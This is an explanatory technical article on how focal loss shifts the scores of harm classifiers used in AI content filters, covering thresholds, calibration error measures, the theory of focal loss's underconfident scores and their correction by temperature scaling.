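# Focal loss and the calibration of harm classifiers used with score thresholds

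## How harm filters use scores, and what focal loss changes in training

Focal loss is a loss formula for training classifiers. A loss formula gives each training example a penalty that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the total penalty. Focal loss shrinks the penalty on examples the classifier already gets right, so difficult examples make up more of the total. Researchers at Facebook introduced it in 2017 for detecting objects in photographs, and others later used it to classify images and text.

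A harm classifier is a model that scores a prompt to an AI system, or the system's output, from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. A harm filter combines a classifier with a threshold and an action, such as blocking the text or sending it to a human reviewer when the score reaches the threshold. Because the filter acts on the score, a change in training that shifts scores can change what gets through, even if the classifier is no better or worse at telling harmful text from harmless text. Focal loss may be such a change.

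### From prompt to decision

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. The classifier processes the text and ends with one raw number, the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a logit of −3 becomes 0.05, and a logit of 1.5 becomes 0.82. If the question about the car gets a logit of 1.5, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a filter with a threshold of 0.9 lets it pass.

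Many current harm classifiers are guard models, which developers build by fine-tuning a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and took the score from the probability of that first token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the two that matter have to be separated from the rest. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual recipe:

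score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two verdict tokens. If they are 12.0 and 10.5, the score is 0.82, the same as for the single logit of 1.5 above. The scores match because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(z_unsafe) gives the sigmoid of z_unsafe − z_safe, which is 1.5 here.

Some designs vary this recipe. The guard model in *Granite Guardian* (2024) answers "Yes" or "No", and the probabilities of all the variants of each word among the likeliest tokens are added up. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) replaces the verdict token with a small scoring layer attached to the model's internal summary of the conversation. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the text fits each of the two labels and compares the results. The last two designs still compute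 one value for harmful and one for safe, then pass the difference through the sigmoid.

The operator decides what a filter does with a score. Na's guard rescores a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stops the answer once the score reaches the threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more, sends a prompt to review if the classifier gives no label a probability above 0.55, and allows everything else. In its moderation guide, OpenAI suggests filtering content, routing it to reviewers or intervening with accounts, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so custom policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". If an operator chose a threshold of 0.7 for one model, the next model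 may score different text above 0.7.

### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can err by passing harmful text or by blocking harmless text. Real counts make the standard measures easier to follow. WildJailbreak is a test set of adversarial prompts; the part in use here has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written in the same style. In *CT0* (2026), a fast classifier scored all 2,210. At a threshold of 0.3, the published rates correspond to these counts:

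| | Score of 0.3 or more (blocked) | Score below 0.3 (passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,778 | 222 |
| Harmless prompts | 14 | 196 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks, here 1,778 of 2,000, or 88.9 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, here 14 of 210, or 6.7 percent. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, here 1,778 of 1,792, or 99.2 percent.

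The test set inflates that last figure, because nine in ten of its prompts are harmful. Suppose the base rate, the share of harmful prompts in the traffic, were 1 percent. Out of 100,000 prompts, the filter would block about 889 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 6,600 of the 99,000 harmless ones, and precision would fall to about 12 percent. The real figure would probably be better, because ordinary harmless prompts should set off fewer false alarms than the 210 harmless test prompts, which resemble attacks. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision changes with the base rate even when the prompts within each group stay similar.

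Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises recall to 95.5 percent and the false-positive rate to 16.2 percent. Each threshold gives one such pair of rates, and the set of possible pairs depends only on the ranking, which is the order of the inputs by score. A common summary of the ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here it is 0.966.

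A classifier's scores can change even when its ranking of prompts does not. If the developers retrain this classifier and every prompt keeps its place in the order, but prompts that used to score 0.2 now score 0.3, the AUROC is still 0.966. But an operator who has left the threshold at 0.3 now gets the trade-off that a threshold of 0.2 used to give, with 34 harmless prompts blocked instead of 14.

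The size of such an effect depends on how many inputs score close to the threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), moving the threshold mattered less for the harmful requests in AdvBench than for the unsafe prompts in XSTest because of where each set's scores lay. Testing only on blatant requests can therefore make a filter look less sensitive to the threshold than it is.

### Calibration and how to measure it

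Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 80 percent of inputs with a score of 0.8 are harmful under the labelling policy, and likewise for every other score. A classifier can rank inputs well without being calibrated. The true probability for a given kind of input is the share of those inputs that are harmful. Overconfident scores are too close to 0 or 1, and underconfident scores are too close to 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident.

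Work on filters also uses "calibrated" in another sense. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls a guardrail calibrated when its threshold produces the intended false-positive and true-positive rates. An operator can tune a threshold to produce the intended false-positive rate even if the scores don't match how often the content is harmful.

Researchers usually measure calibration on confidence, the probability a classifier gives to the label it rates most likely. A score of 0.9 is 90 percent confidence in "harmful", and a score of 0.1 is 90 percent confidence in "harmless". In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy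 against confidence. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Take 100 predictions in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
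|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The ECE is 0.075, or 7.5 percent. Accuracy falls short of confidence in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident.

Confidence is an awkward quantity for a filter because it groups inputs from both ends of the score range. Suppose 100 inputs score 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are harmful. All 200 predictions have a confidence of 0.9, and 180 are correct, so the ECE is zero, even though each score is 0.1 higher than the share of harmful inputs in its group. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) distinguishes this measure from a version for two-class problems that bins the positive-class score directly. For a filter, that version compares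 the average score in each bin with the share of harmful inputs. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) defines ECE in this second way, which gives 0.1 for the 200 inputs.

Binning by score leaves a larger problem for harm filters, because ECE weights each bin by its size and almost all traffic falls in the lowest bin when harm is rare. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 inputs have an average score of 0.002, and 0.1 percent of them are harmful. The other 1,000 score about 0.6, but only 300 of them are harmful. The gap is 0.001 in the large group and 0.3 in the small one. The ECE is therefore 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 0.4 percent. Liu and colleagues treat values above 10 percent as poor, so 0.4 percent looks excellent. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks all 1,000 inputs in the small group, including 700 harmless ones.

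ECE also uses absolute gaps between scores and true frequencies, so at a low base rate it can be small just because all the numbers in it are small. Matsubara and colleagues compare a score of 0.49 where the true frequency is 0.50 with a score of 0.0001 where it is 0.01. The gaps are almost the same size, though the second score is wrong by a factor of 100. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model that always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence, has an ECE of zero. A harm classifier that gave every input the base rate as its score would also have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

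Changing the bins helps only partly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) also reports a version of ECE with an equal number of predictions in each bin. With 15 such bins, the top one in the example above would hold about 6,700 inputs, so the 1,000 that matter would be mixed with thousands that score near zero. Narrow bins around the threshold avoid this but may contain very few inputs, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the high variance of sparse bins among the weaknesses of ECE. Reporting the error separately for harmful and harmless inputs, or for a band of scores around the threshold, helps more. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) provides evidence from medicine for splitting by class. It found substantially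 larger calibration error for the positive class (patients with the condition) than for the negative class, across three model families and several choices of bins.

### From cross-entropy to focal loss

The standard loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label: the score itself if the input is harmful, and 1 minus the score if it is harmless. With natural logarithms,

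cross-entropy = −log(p)

The loss is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^gamma × log(p)

The setting gamma fixes how strongly the formula down-weights easy examples. At gamma = 0 the factor is 1 and focal loss is plain cross-entropy. At gamma = 2, an easy example with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.3 come out as follows:

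| | Cross-entropy | Factor (1 − p)² | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy example, p = 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| Hard example, p = 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.49 | 0.590 |

Focal loss reduces the easy example's loss to 1 percent of its cross-entropy value and the hard example's to 49 percent. The hard example's loss is then about 560 times the easy one's, compared with about 11 times under cross-entropy.

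Training responds to the slope of the loss, which shrinks by a somewhat different amount. Mukhoti and colleagues derive the ratio between the two slopes:

(1 − p)^gamma − gamma × p × (1 − p)^(gamma − 1) × log(p)

With gamma at 2, this factor is 0.029 for the easy example and 0.996 for the hard one. The hard example therefore influences training almost as much as before, while the easy one keeps about 3 percent of its influence.

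*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the formula to deal with an imbalance in training data. Dense object detectors classify around 100,000 candidate locations in each image as an object or as background. Only a few contain an object, and most of the rest are obviously background. Each easy location adds very little loss, but together they outweigh the informative ones. In the table's example of 1,000 easy locations and 10 hard ones, the hard ones supply 10 percent of the total loss under cross-entropy and 85 percent under focal loss. Earlier detectors dealt with the imbalance by discarding most of the background before or during training, whereas focal loss made it practical to train on every location.

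On COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, average precision rose from 31.1 with cross-entropy to 34.0 with focal loss at gamma = 2, when each used its best class weighting. Gamma = 2 worked best of the values Lin and colleagues tried, though the detector was fairly robust to values of gamma between 0.5 and 5.

Focal loss was not designed to improve calibration. Average precision depends on the order of the detections, so a loss that distorted the scores without changing their order would have done just as well on that metric. Harm filters face a problem much like the detector's, since most prompts are plainly harmless and only a few are harmful or borderline, so focal loss is a natural thing to try. This similarity is a reason to hope for better ranking, but it doesn't ensure that the scores will be well calibrated.

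Mukhoti and colleagues later proposed using focal loss to make classifiers less overconfident, which Lin and colleagues had not tried to do. Cross-entropy on a training example reaches zero only at p = 1, so training keeps raising p long after the predicted labels are correct. Focal loss weakens this effect where p is already high. It is also not a proper loss, meaning that a score equal to the true probability does not always minimise its expected value. The mechanism that reduces overconfidence could therefore move scores too far towards 0.5.

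Developers can also adjust the scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by a single positive number T before the sigmoid turns the logits into scores. They fit T on labelled data kept out of training. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 moves them away from it, while the ranking stays the same.

Two questions remain for a harm classifier. Does training with focal loss shift its scores, and if so, in which direction and by how much? If the operator can rescale the scores or move the threshold, does the shift still change what the filter blocks?

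## What the mathematics says about scores from focal loss

Focal loss shifts a classifier's scores. For an idealised classifier, which has unlimited training data and reaches the lowest possible average loss, the direction and size of the shift follow from the loss formula alone. With two labels, harmful and harmless, every score lies closer to 0.5 than the true probability does, except where the true probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. The size of the shift depends only on gamma and the true probability, and a closed formula removes it. Real classifiers differ from this ideal, sometimes greatly, but it shows the direction in which focal loss pushes their scores.

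### Proper losses

Suppose a training set contains 100 prompts that a classifier cannot tell apart, such as near-identical questions about picking a lock. Reviewers labelled 80 of them harmful and 20 harmless. The classifier has to give all 100 the same score. The calibrated score is 0.8, but whether training produces that score depends on the loss.

With cross-entropy it does. Write eta for the true probability and q for the score. The average loss over prompts of this kind is

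−eta × log(q) − (1 − eta) × log(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to q is

(q − eta) / (q × (1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below eta and positive when q is above it, so the average loss is lowest at q = eta. A loss with this property for every value of eta is proper. It is strictly proper if no other score gives an equally low average loss. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) gives the same derivation for squared error, where the slope is 2 × (q − eta) and again crosses zero only at the true probability.

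Some natural-looking losses are not strictly proper. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) lists 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, as proper but not strictly proper, and absolute error as not proper at all. For the lock-picking prompts, any score above 0.5 means all 100 are labelled harmful, 20 of them wrongly, so 0-1 loss is the same at 0.6 as at 0.8. Under absolute error the average loss is 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q, which keeps falling as q rises, so the best score is 1. A classifier that minimised absolute error would therefore be overconfident, whereas focal loss leads to underconfident scores.

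### The score that minimises focal loss

The table gives the total loss over the 100 prompts for several scores, with gamma at 2 for focal loss.

| Score given to all 100 prompts | Total cross-entropy | Total focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| 0.63 | 56.8 | 13.0 |
| 0.80 | 50.0 | 21.3 |
| 0.90 | 54.5 | 37.4 |

In the 80-in-100 case, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.8, and solving the equation below puts the minimum of focal loss at 0.63. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, use the same case and put the focal loss minimum at around 0.62. They add that a suitable gamma can produce any score between 0.5 and 0.8.

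The difference comes from the slopes. At a score of 0.8, each of the 80 harmful prompts pushes the score up with a cross-entropy slope of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the 20 harmless ones pushes it down with a slope of 1/0.2, or 5. Both sides total 100, so the score stays at 0.8. Focal loss multiplies each slope by the factor that Mukhoti and colleagues derived, written here as g(p), where p is again the probability given to the correct label.

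The harmful prompts have p = 0.8, where g is 0.11, and the harmless prompts have p = 0.2, where g is 1.16. The upward push shrinks to 11 while the downward push grows to 116, so the score falls. As it falls, the harmful prompts become harder and the harmless ones easier, until the two pushes balance at a score of 0.63, at about 46 each. Because the 80 harmful prompts are the easier ones, focal loss gives the 20 harmless prompts more than their share of influence.

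For any true probability, the balance point satisfies

eta × g(q) / q = (1 − eta) × g(1 − q) / (1 − q)

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the ideal score is above 0.5 exactly when the true probability is, so a classifier that picks the likelier label still makes as few errors as possible. (This property is called "classification-calibrated", although it does not make the scores calibrated.) They also proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any gamma above 0. With two labels, the ideal score is underconfident except when the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0.5 the two labels affect the score equally in opposite directions, and at 0 or 1 every example has the same label, so the loss can fall to zero.

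The gap between the ideal score and the true probability widens as gamma increases. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) proves that as gamma grows without limit, the ideal score approaches 0.5 for every input with mixed labels.

### Recovering the true probability

No simple formula gives the ideal score q from the true probability eta. The reverse direction is easy, though, and it is the useful one, since an operator has the score and wants the probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues define

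h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^gamma − gamma × (1 − v)^(gamma − 1) × v × log(v)]

which is v divided by g(v). Rearranging the balance equation then gives

eta = h(q) / [h(q) + h(1 − q)]

Take a score of 0.8 with gamma at 2. The factor g(0.8) is 0.111, so h(0.8) is 7.18. The factor g(0.2) is 1.155, so h(0.2) is 0.173. The true probability is therefore 7.18 / (7.18 + 0.173), or 0.976. The same steps give the other rows:

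| Score q | h(q) | h(1 − q) | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 31.07 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.481 | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 2.919 | 0.301 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 7.181 | 0.173 | 0.976 |
| 0.9 | 31.07 | 0.082 | 0.997 |

The shift is large for the most common setting of gamma. In the ideal case, more than nine in ten inputs with a score of 0.7 are harmful, while only about one in 380 with a score of 0.1 are. Inputs with a 1 percent chance of being harmful get an ideal score of 0.15, and those with a 0.1 percent chance get 0.07. Most inputs to a harm filter are this unlikely to be harmful, so focal loss would raise the scores of ordinary harmless prompts well above zero. The effect on the filter depends on its threshold.

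The correction needs no data, because gamma is its only setting, and it never changes which label has the highest score. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem with one input variable, three classes and known true probabilities. They trained small networks with focal loss at gamma 1 and gamma 5. These networks made about as many errors as one trained with cross-entropy, but their top scores were too low, especially at gamma 5. The correction brought the calibration error almost to zero. Temperature scaling reduced the error, but it remained large.

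Focal loss is improper when its scores are read directly as probabilities, but a fixed formula recovers the true probability from them. In *Calm Composite Losses*, Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) show that several improper losses become strictly proper once the right function converts the classifier's outputs into probabilities, and Shah and colleagues cite this work as covering focal loss. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) shows that, for losses of this type, the ideal classifier makes the right decision at every threshold if and only if the proper part is strictly proper. This guarantee applies to the converted scores. On raw focal-loss scores, a threshold of 0.5 still divides inputs at a true probability of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.9 divides them at 0.997.

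### Why more classes can reverse the effect

With many classes, the ideal score can also be too high. The factor g(p) rises from 1 at p = 0 to a peak, then falls to 0 at p = 1. With gamma at 2, the peak is at about p = 0.10, and g drops below 1 at about p = 0.30. If the top class's score is below the peak, every class is on the rising part of the curve, so the top class has the largest factor and its score is raised the most relative to its true probability. Suppose a classifier with 20 classes gives its top class a score of 0.10 and splits the remaining 0.90 equally among the other 19. The correction gives the top class a probability of 0.097, so the score was slightly overconfident.

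Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the ideal top score is too high whenever it lies at or below the peak, and too low whenever it lies at or above the point where g returns to 1. Between those points, whether it is too high or too low depends on the other classes' scores. They searched numerically and found overconfidence with as few as five classes, though only for gamma of 0.03 or less. The point where g returns to 1 is always below 0.5, so a top score above 0.5 is underconfident for any number of classes. With two classes, the top score cannot be below 0.5, which is why the two-class result has no overconfident region.

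Komisarenko and Kull state that the correction raises the top score for any number of classes. The 20-class example and the theorem of Charoenphakdee and colleagues both contradict this. Neither affects the two-class result, on which the rest of their analysis of harmful-or-harmless scores would depend.

Focal loss's effect on rare classes also depends on the number of classes. Shah and colleagues prove that with two classes, focal loss always raises the ideal score of the less likely one. With four or more classes, it can push a very small probability even lower, which they call over-suppression.

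The two-class result applies to most harm classifiers. A classifier that scores several hazard categories, each with its own sigmoid, solves a separate two-class problem for each category. A guard model that gives its verdict as a token technically has many thousands of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. But fine-tuning soon moves nearly all of the probability onto the two verdict tokens, and the two-class formulas should then hold closely.

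### Focal loss as cross-entropy's cousin with a fixed temperature

Komisarenko and Kull split focal loss into a proper loss and a fixed map that raises confidence, which is the correction formula. Training with focal loss therefore gives the same gradients as adding a final layer that converts each score q into the corresponding eta and training the extended classifier with the proper loss. Practitioners usually read the score before this imaginary layer, where it is too close to 0.5.

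For two classes the map is almost the same as temperature scaling. Komisarenko and Kull fitted the closest temperature for a range of gammas and found

1/T ≈ 0.95 × gamma + 0.85

With gamma at 2, this gives 1/T = 2.75. The correction therefore multiplies every logit by about 2.75, the factor by which focal loss shrank them. For scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it gives probabilities of 0.753, 0.911, 0.978 and 0.998. The exact values are 0.748, 0.906, 0.976 and 0.997, so the error is at most 0.006 at these scores. Most of it comes from fitting one straight line to all the gammas. A factor of 2.68, chosen for gamma = 2 alone, reproduces all four values to within 0.001.

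Komisarenko and Kull also prove limits on how far the map can stray from temperature scaling. For any score, it lies between the temperature scalings with

1/T = gamma + 1 and 1/T = gamma + 1 − log(gamma + 1) / 2

At gamma = 2, the limits are 3 and 2.45. Shah and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They showed that the logit of the ideal score lies between the true probability's logit divided by gamma and the same logit divided by gamma + 1. For a true probability of 0.05 and gamma = 2, their limits on the score are 0.19 and 0.27, and the ideal score is 0.25.

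Because of this match, if a two-class filter behaved ideally, an operator who did not know its gamma could fit one temperature on labelled data and remove nearly all of the shift. A single temperature works less well with more classes. Komisarenko and Kull found errors of up to 8 percentage points for three classes at high gamma, which is consistent with the gap that temperature scaling left in the three-class experiment.

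The number of classes also changes the strength of the effect. Their fitted lines imply these factors:

| | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line for 1/T | 0.95 × gamma + 0.85 | 0.64 × gamma + 0.91 | 0.47 × gamma + 0.85 |
| gamma = 2 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| gamma = 3 | 3.70 | 2.83 | 2.26 |

Komisarenko and Kull use the built-in temperature of focal loss to explain why an improper loss often gives better calibration on new data. Networks trained with cross-entropy are well calibrated on their training data but overconfident on test data, and typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to correct this. Komisarenko and Kull take the built-in temperature of focal loss at commonly used gammas to be about 0.4 to 0.5. If focal loss makes scores underconfident on the training data by that much, and moving to new data makes them overconfident by the usual amount,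 the two temperatures multiply to about 1 and the errors cancel.

The argument assumes, without proof, that the move to new data affects focal loss and cross-entropy equally. It also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the built-in temperature is 0.36 at gamma = 2 and 0.27 at gamma = 3, so the errors would cancel only if the classifier were overconfident by a factor of nearly 3 or nearly 4, respectively. The fitted line gives a gamma of only about 1.2 to offset a temperature of 2. A gamma that works well for sorting images into many classes could therefore overcorrect in a harm classifier, even if both models were equally overconfident initially.

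### The entropy and gradient arguments

Mukhoti and colleagues gave two reasons why focal loss should reduce overconfidence. One uses entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels it is highest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. They prove that

focal loss ≥ divergence − gamma × entropy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the amount by which the average cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value, so it is zero when the scores equal the true probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy reduces only this divergence. In the focal-loss inequality, higher entropy also lowers the right-hand side, and a larger gamma gives entropy more weight.

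This inequality does not prove underconfidence, because it only makes focal loss an upper bound on the right-hand side, and an upper bound can have its minimum at a different score from the quantity below it. The derivation also requires gamma to be at least 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the argument suggests only underconfidence, so it cannot explain the overconfident cases with many classes. Still, it gives the right direction for the lock-picking prompts. At gamma = 2, the right-hand side is lowest at a score of 0.60, close to the 0.63 that minimises focal loss. Shah and colleagues later supplied a proof by showing that the ideal scores have at least as much entropy as the true probabilities whenever there is no over-suppression, and over-suppression never happens with two classes.

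The other reason concerns how training proceeds. Mukhoti and colleagues use g(p) to compare the gradients of focal loss and cross-entropy. A gradient is the set of slopes that the training procedure uses to adjust the network's weights. Focal loss has the larger gradient when p is below a cut-off and the smaller one when p is above it. The cut-off is about 0.37 for gamma = 1, 0.30 for gamma = 2 and 0.25 for gamma = 3. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that underconfidence becomes certain at the same point, because both results depend on where g crosses 1.

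Early in training, while p is low for many examples, confidence rises slightly faster than under cross-entropy. At gamma = 2, the boost never exceeds 22 percent. Once p passes the cut-off, the gradient shrinks quickly. A network can lower its cross-entropy by enlarging its weights, which scales up all the logits and makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones. Focal loss weakens the incentive to do this.

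Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated this by training a logistic regression with two weights on 4,000 points, 10 percent of which had flipped labels. A model this small cannot memorise the flipped points. Cross-entropy and focal loss with gamma = 1 produced the same boundary between the classes, but the weights were much larger under cross-entropy. Nearly all of the cross-entropy model's wrong predictions had a confidence above 90 percent, while the focal-loss model's wrong predictions had far lower confidence.

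The gradient also limits which values of gamma are practical. When gamma is 7 or more, the gradient almost vanishes by the time p reaches 0.5, and Mukhoti and colleagues warn that training then stalls while the predictions are still ambiguous. *A Note on the Stability of the Focal Loss* (van Leeuwen et al., 2025) found that the gradients are numerically unstable for gamma between 0 and 1. The exponent gamma − 1 is negative in that range, so the term (1 − p)^(gamma − 1) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

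Focal loss moves the ideal score because it shrinks the gradients of prompts with the more common label much more than those of prompts with the less common label. If it shrank the gradients of the harmful and the harmless lock-picking prompts by the same factor, they would still balance at 0.8, but training would take longer to get there.

### Memorised labels and mixed labels

Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss is not proper in general, but add that for ordinary training labels, minimising it makes the predicted probabilities equal to the target. Charoenphakdee and colleagues' proof that the ideal scores differ from the true probabilities is also correct, because the target Mukhoti and colleagues refer to is the training label, not the true probability.

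An ordinary training label is one-hot, which means it puts all the probability on one class. For a single example with such a label, focal loss, like cross-entropy, reaches zero only when the model gives the labelled class a probability of 1. If a network is large enough to memorise every example, both losses are therefore lowest when every score is 0 or 1.

Each lock-picking prompt has a one-hot label, but the classifier cannot tell the prompts apart and has to give them all the same score. The score that minimises focal loss therefore depends on the average of their labels. That average is 0.8, and the loss is lowest at a score of 0.63. Mukhoti and colleagues report the same behaviour in their appendix, where they computed the score that minimises focal loss for a range of mixed targets and found it closer to 0.5 than the target each time.

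A trained harm classifier is somewhere between the two cases. Few prompts in its training data are exact duplicates, so it could memorise them all. But it is useful only if it treats similar prompts alike, and similar prompts have different labels where reviewers disagree or the policy is vague. The theory of mixed labels applies to the extent that the classifier generalises across such prompts. The more it memorises them instead, the closer its training scores come to 0 and 1, and the less the correction formula suits them. Networks that overfit in this way can be overconfident even after training with focal loss, and the correction then makes the overconfidence worse.

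### What the ideal case assumes

*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2025) describes the guarantee of proper losses in terms of the full risk, the average loss over everything the classifier might encounter. A training set is only a sample of those inputs. The results for focal loss have the same limitation, and they also assume that training finds the exact minimum and that the model is flexible enough to give each kind of input its own best score. Komisarenko notes that losses rarely reach their optimum in practice, because samples are finite, optimisation is difficult and both data and models are imperfect. The formulas above are also for plain focal loss, without the class weights that developers often add, which shift the scores further.

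When the assumptions nearly hold, the theory is accurate. Shah and colleagues trained a small network with gamma = 1 to tell whether a handwritten digit was a 1, using 60,000 images. They reduced each image to two coarse features with four possible values each, so there were only 16 different inputs, with thousands of images for each on average. The network's outputs matched the predicted focal-loss scores to within 0.017. Almost every text a harm classifier receives is new, so it can't be trained on thousands of examples of each input.

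In the ideal two-class case, as the score q rises, h(q) rises and h(1 − q) falls, so the true probability also rises. Focal loss therefore ranks inputs in the same order as cross-entropy, and the AUROC is the same. With three or more classes, focal loss is only guaranteed to preserve the order of the classes within a single input. The correction for one class depends on the scores of all the others, so two inputs can swap places when ranked by the score for that class.

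Focal loss therefore does not improve the ranking of an ideal classifier. The better ranking that Lin and colleagues measured in object detection must have come from conditions that the theory leaves out, such as limited data, a limited model or training that stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Focal loss could improve a harm classifier's ranking only under such conditions, and only experiments can show whether it does.

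## Other ways of giving hard examples more weight

Focal loss is one of several methods that focus training on hard examples. Boosting and hard example mining are older, and some newer variants of focal loss change its weights to improve calibration. In the ideal case, most methods that favour hard examples produce scores too close to 0.5. Class weights and oversampling, which favour a label regardless of difficulty, move every score in the same direction.

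Odds make the comparison easier. The true odds are the probability that an input is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a true probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The score odds are q / (1 − q), and their logarithm is the logit.

### Focal weights held constant

Raising p lowers focal loss in two ways, by reducing the cross-entropy and by reducing the weight (1 − p)^gamma. A developer can remove the second effect by treating the weight as a constant when computing the slope. Lin, Tao and colleagues proposed this in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) because the slope factor of standard focal loss peaks at a moderately low p, so the hardest examples do not get the most weight.

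The ideal score is simpler than for standard focal loss. Harmful prompts push the score up with a slope of (1 − q)^gamma / q, and harmless ones push it down with a slope of q^gamma / (1 − q). The two sides balance when

eta × (1 − q)^gamma / q = (1 − eta) × q^gamma / (1 − q)

Collecting the terms in q gives

eta / (1 − eta) = [q / (1 − q)]^(gamma + 1)

With constant weights, the true odds are the score odds raised to the power gamma + 1. The true logit is therefore the score's logit times gamma + 1, which is exactly temperature scaling with 1/T = gamma + 1. Komisarenko and Kull proved that for standard focal loss this multiplier is only an upper limit, so constant weights shift the scores slightly further. At gamma = 2, the lock-picking prompts with true odds of 4 get score odds of 1.59, the cube root of 4, which is a score of 0.61, compared with 0.63 under standard focal loss. An operator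 can recover the true probability by tripling the score's logit and converting the result back to a probability. With more than two classes, the match to temperature scaling is no longer exact.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, holding the focal weights constant reduced ECE from 1.26 to 0.88 percent and accuracy from 95.0 to 94.7 percent. Weighting instead by the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the label, gave an ECE of 0.74 percent. Lin, Tao and colleagues offer a proof that this weight makes the ideal scores equal the true probabilities, but the proof computes the weight from the true probabilities, and training has to compute it from the labels. With two labels, the Brier weight is 2 × (1 − p)², a constant multiple of the focal weight at gamma = 2, so the true odds are again the cube of the score odds.

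### Hard example mining and boosting

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) introduced a blunter method for object detection, called online hard example mining. It computes the loss on many examples and then trains only on those with the highest loss. In effect, it gives examples a weight of 1 if their loss is above a cut-off and 0 if it is below.

Suppose the cut-off excludes every example with p above 0.95. For inputs whose true probability of being harmful is between 0.05 and 0.95, examples with both labels stay in training, and the ideal score is the true probability. For inputs that are 99 percent likely to be harmful, the harmful examples drop out once the score passes 0.95, and the few harmless ones pull it back down until it settles at 0.95. Inputs that are 99.9 percent likely to be harmful settle at the same score. Likewise, inputs with a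 1 percent and a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful both settle at 0.05.

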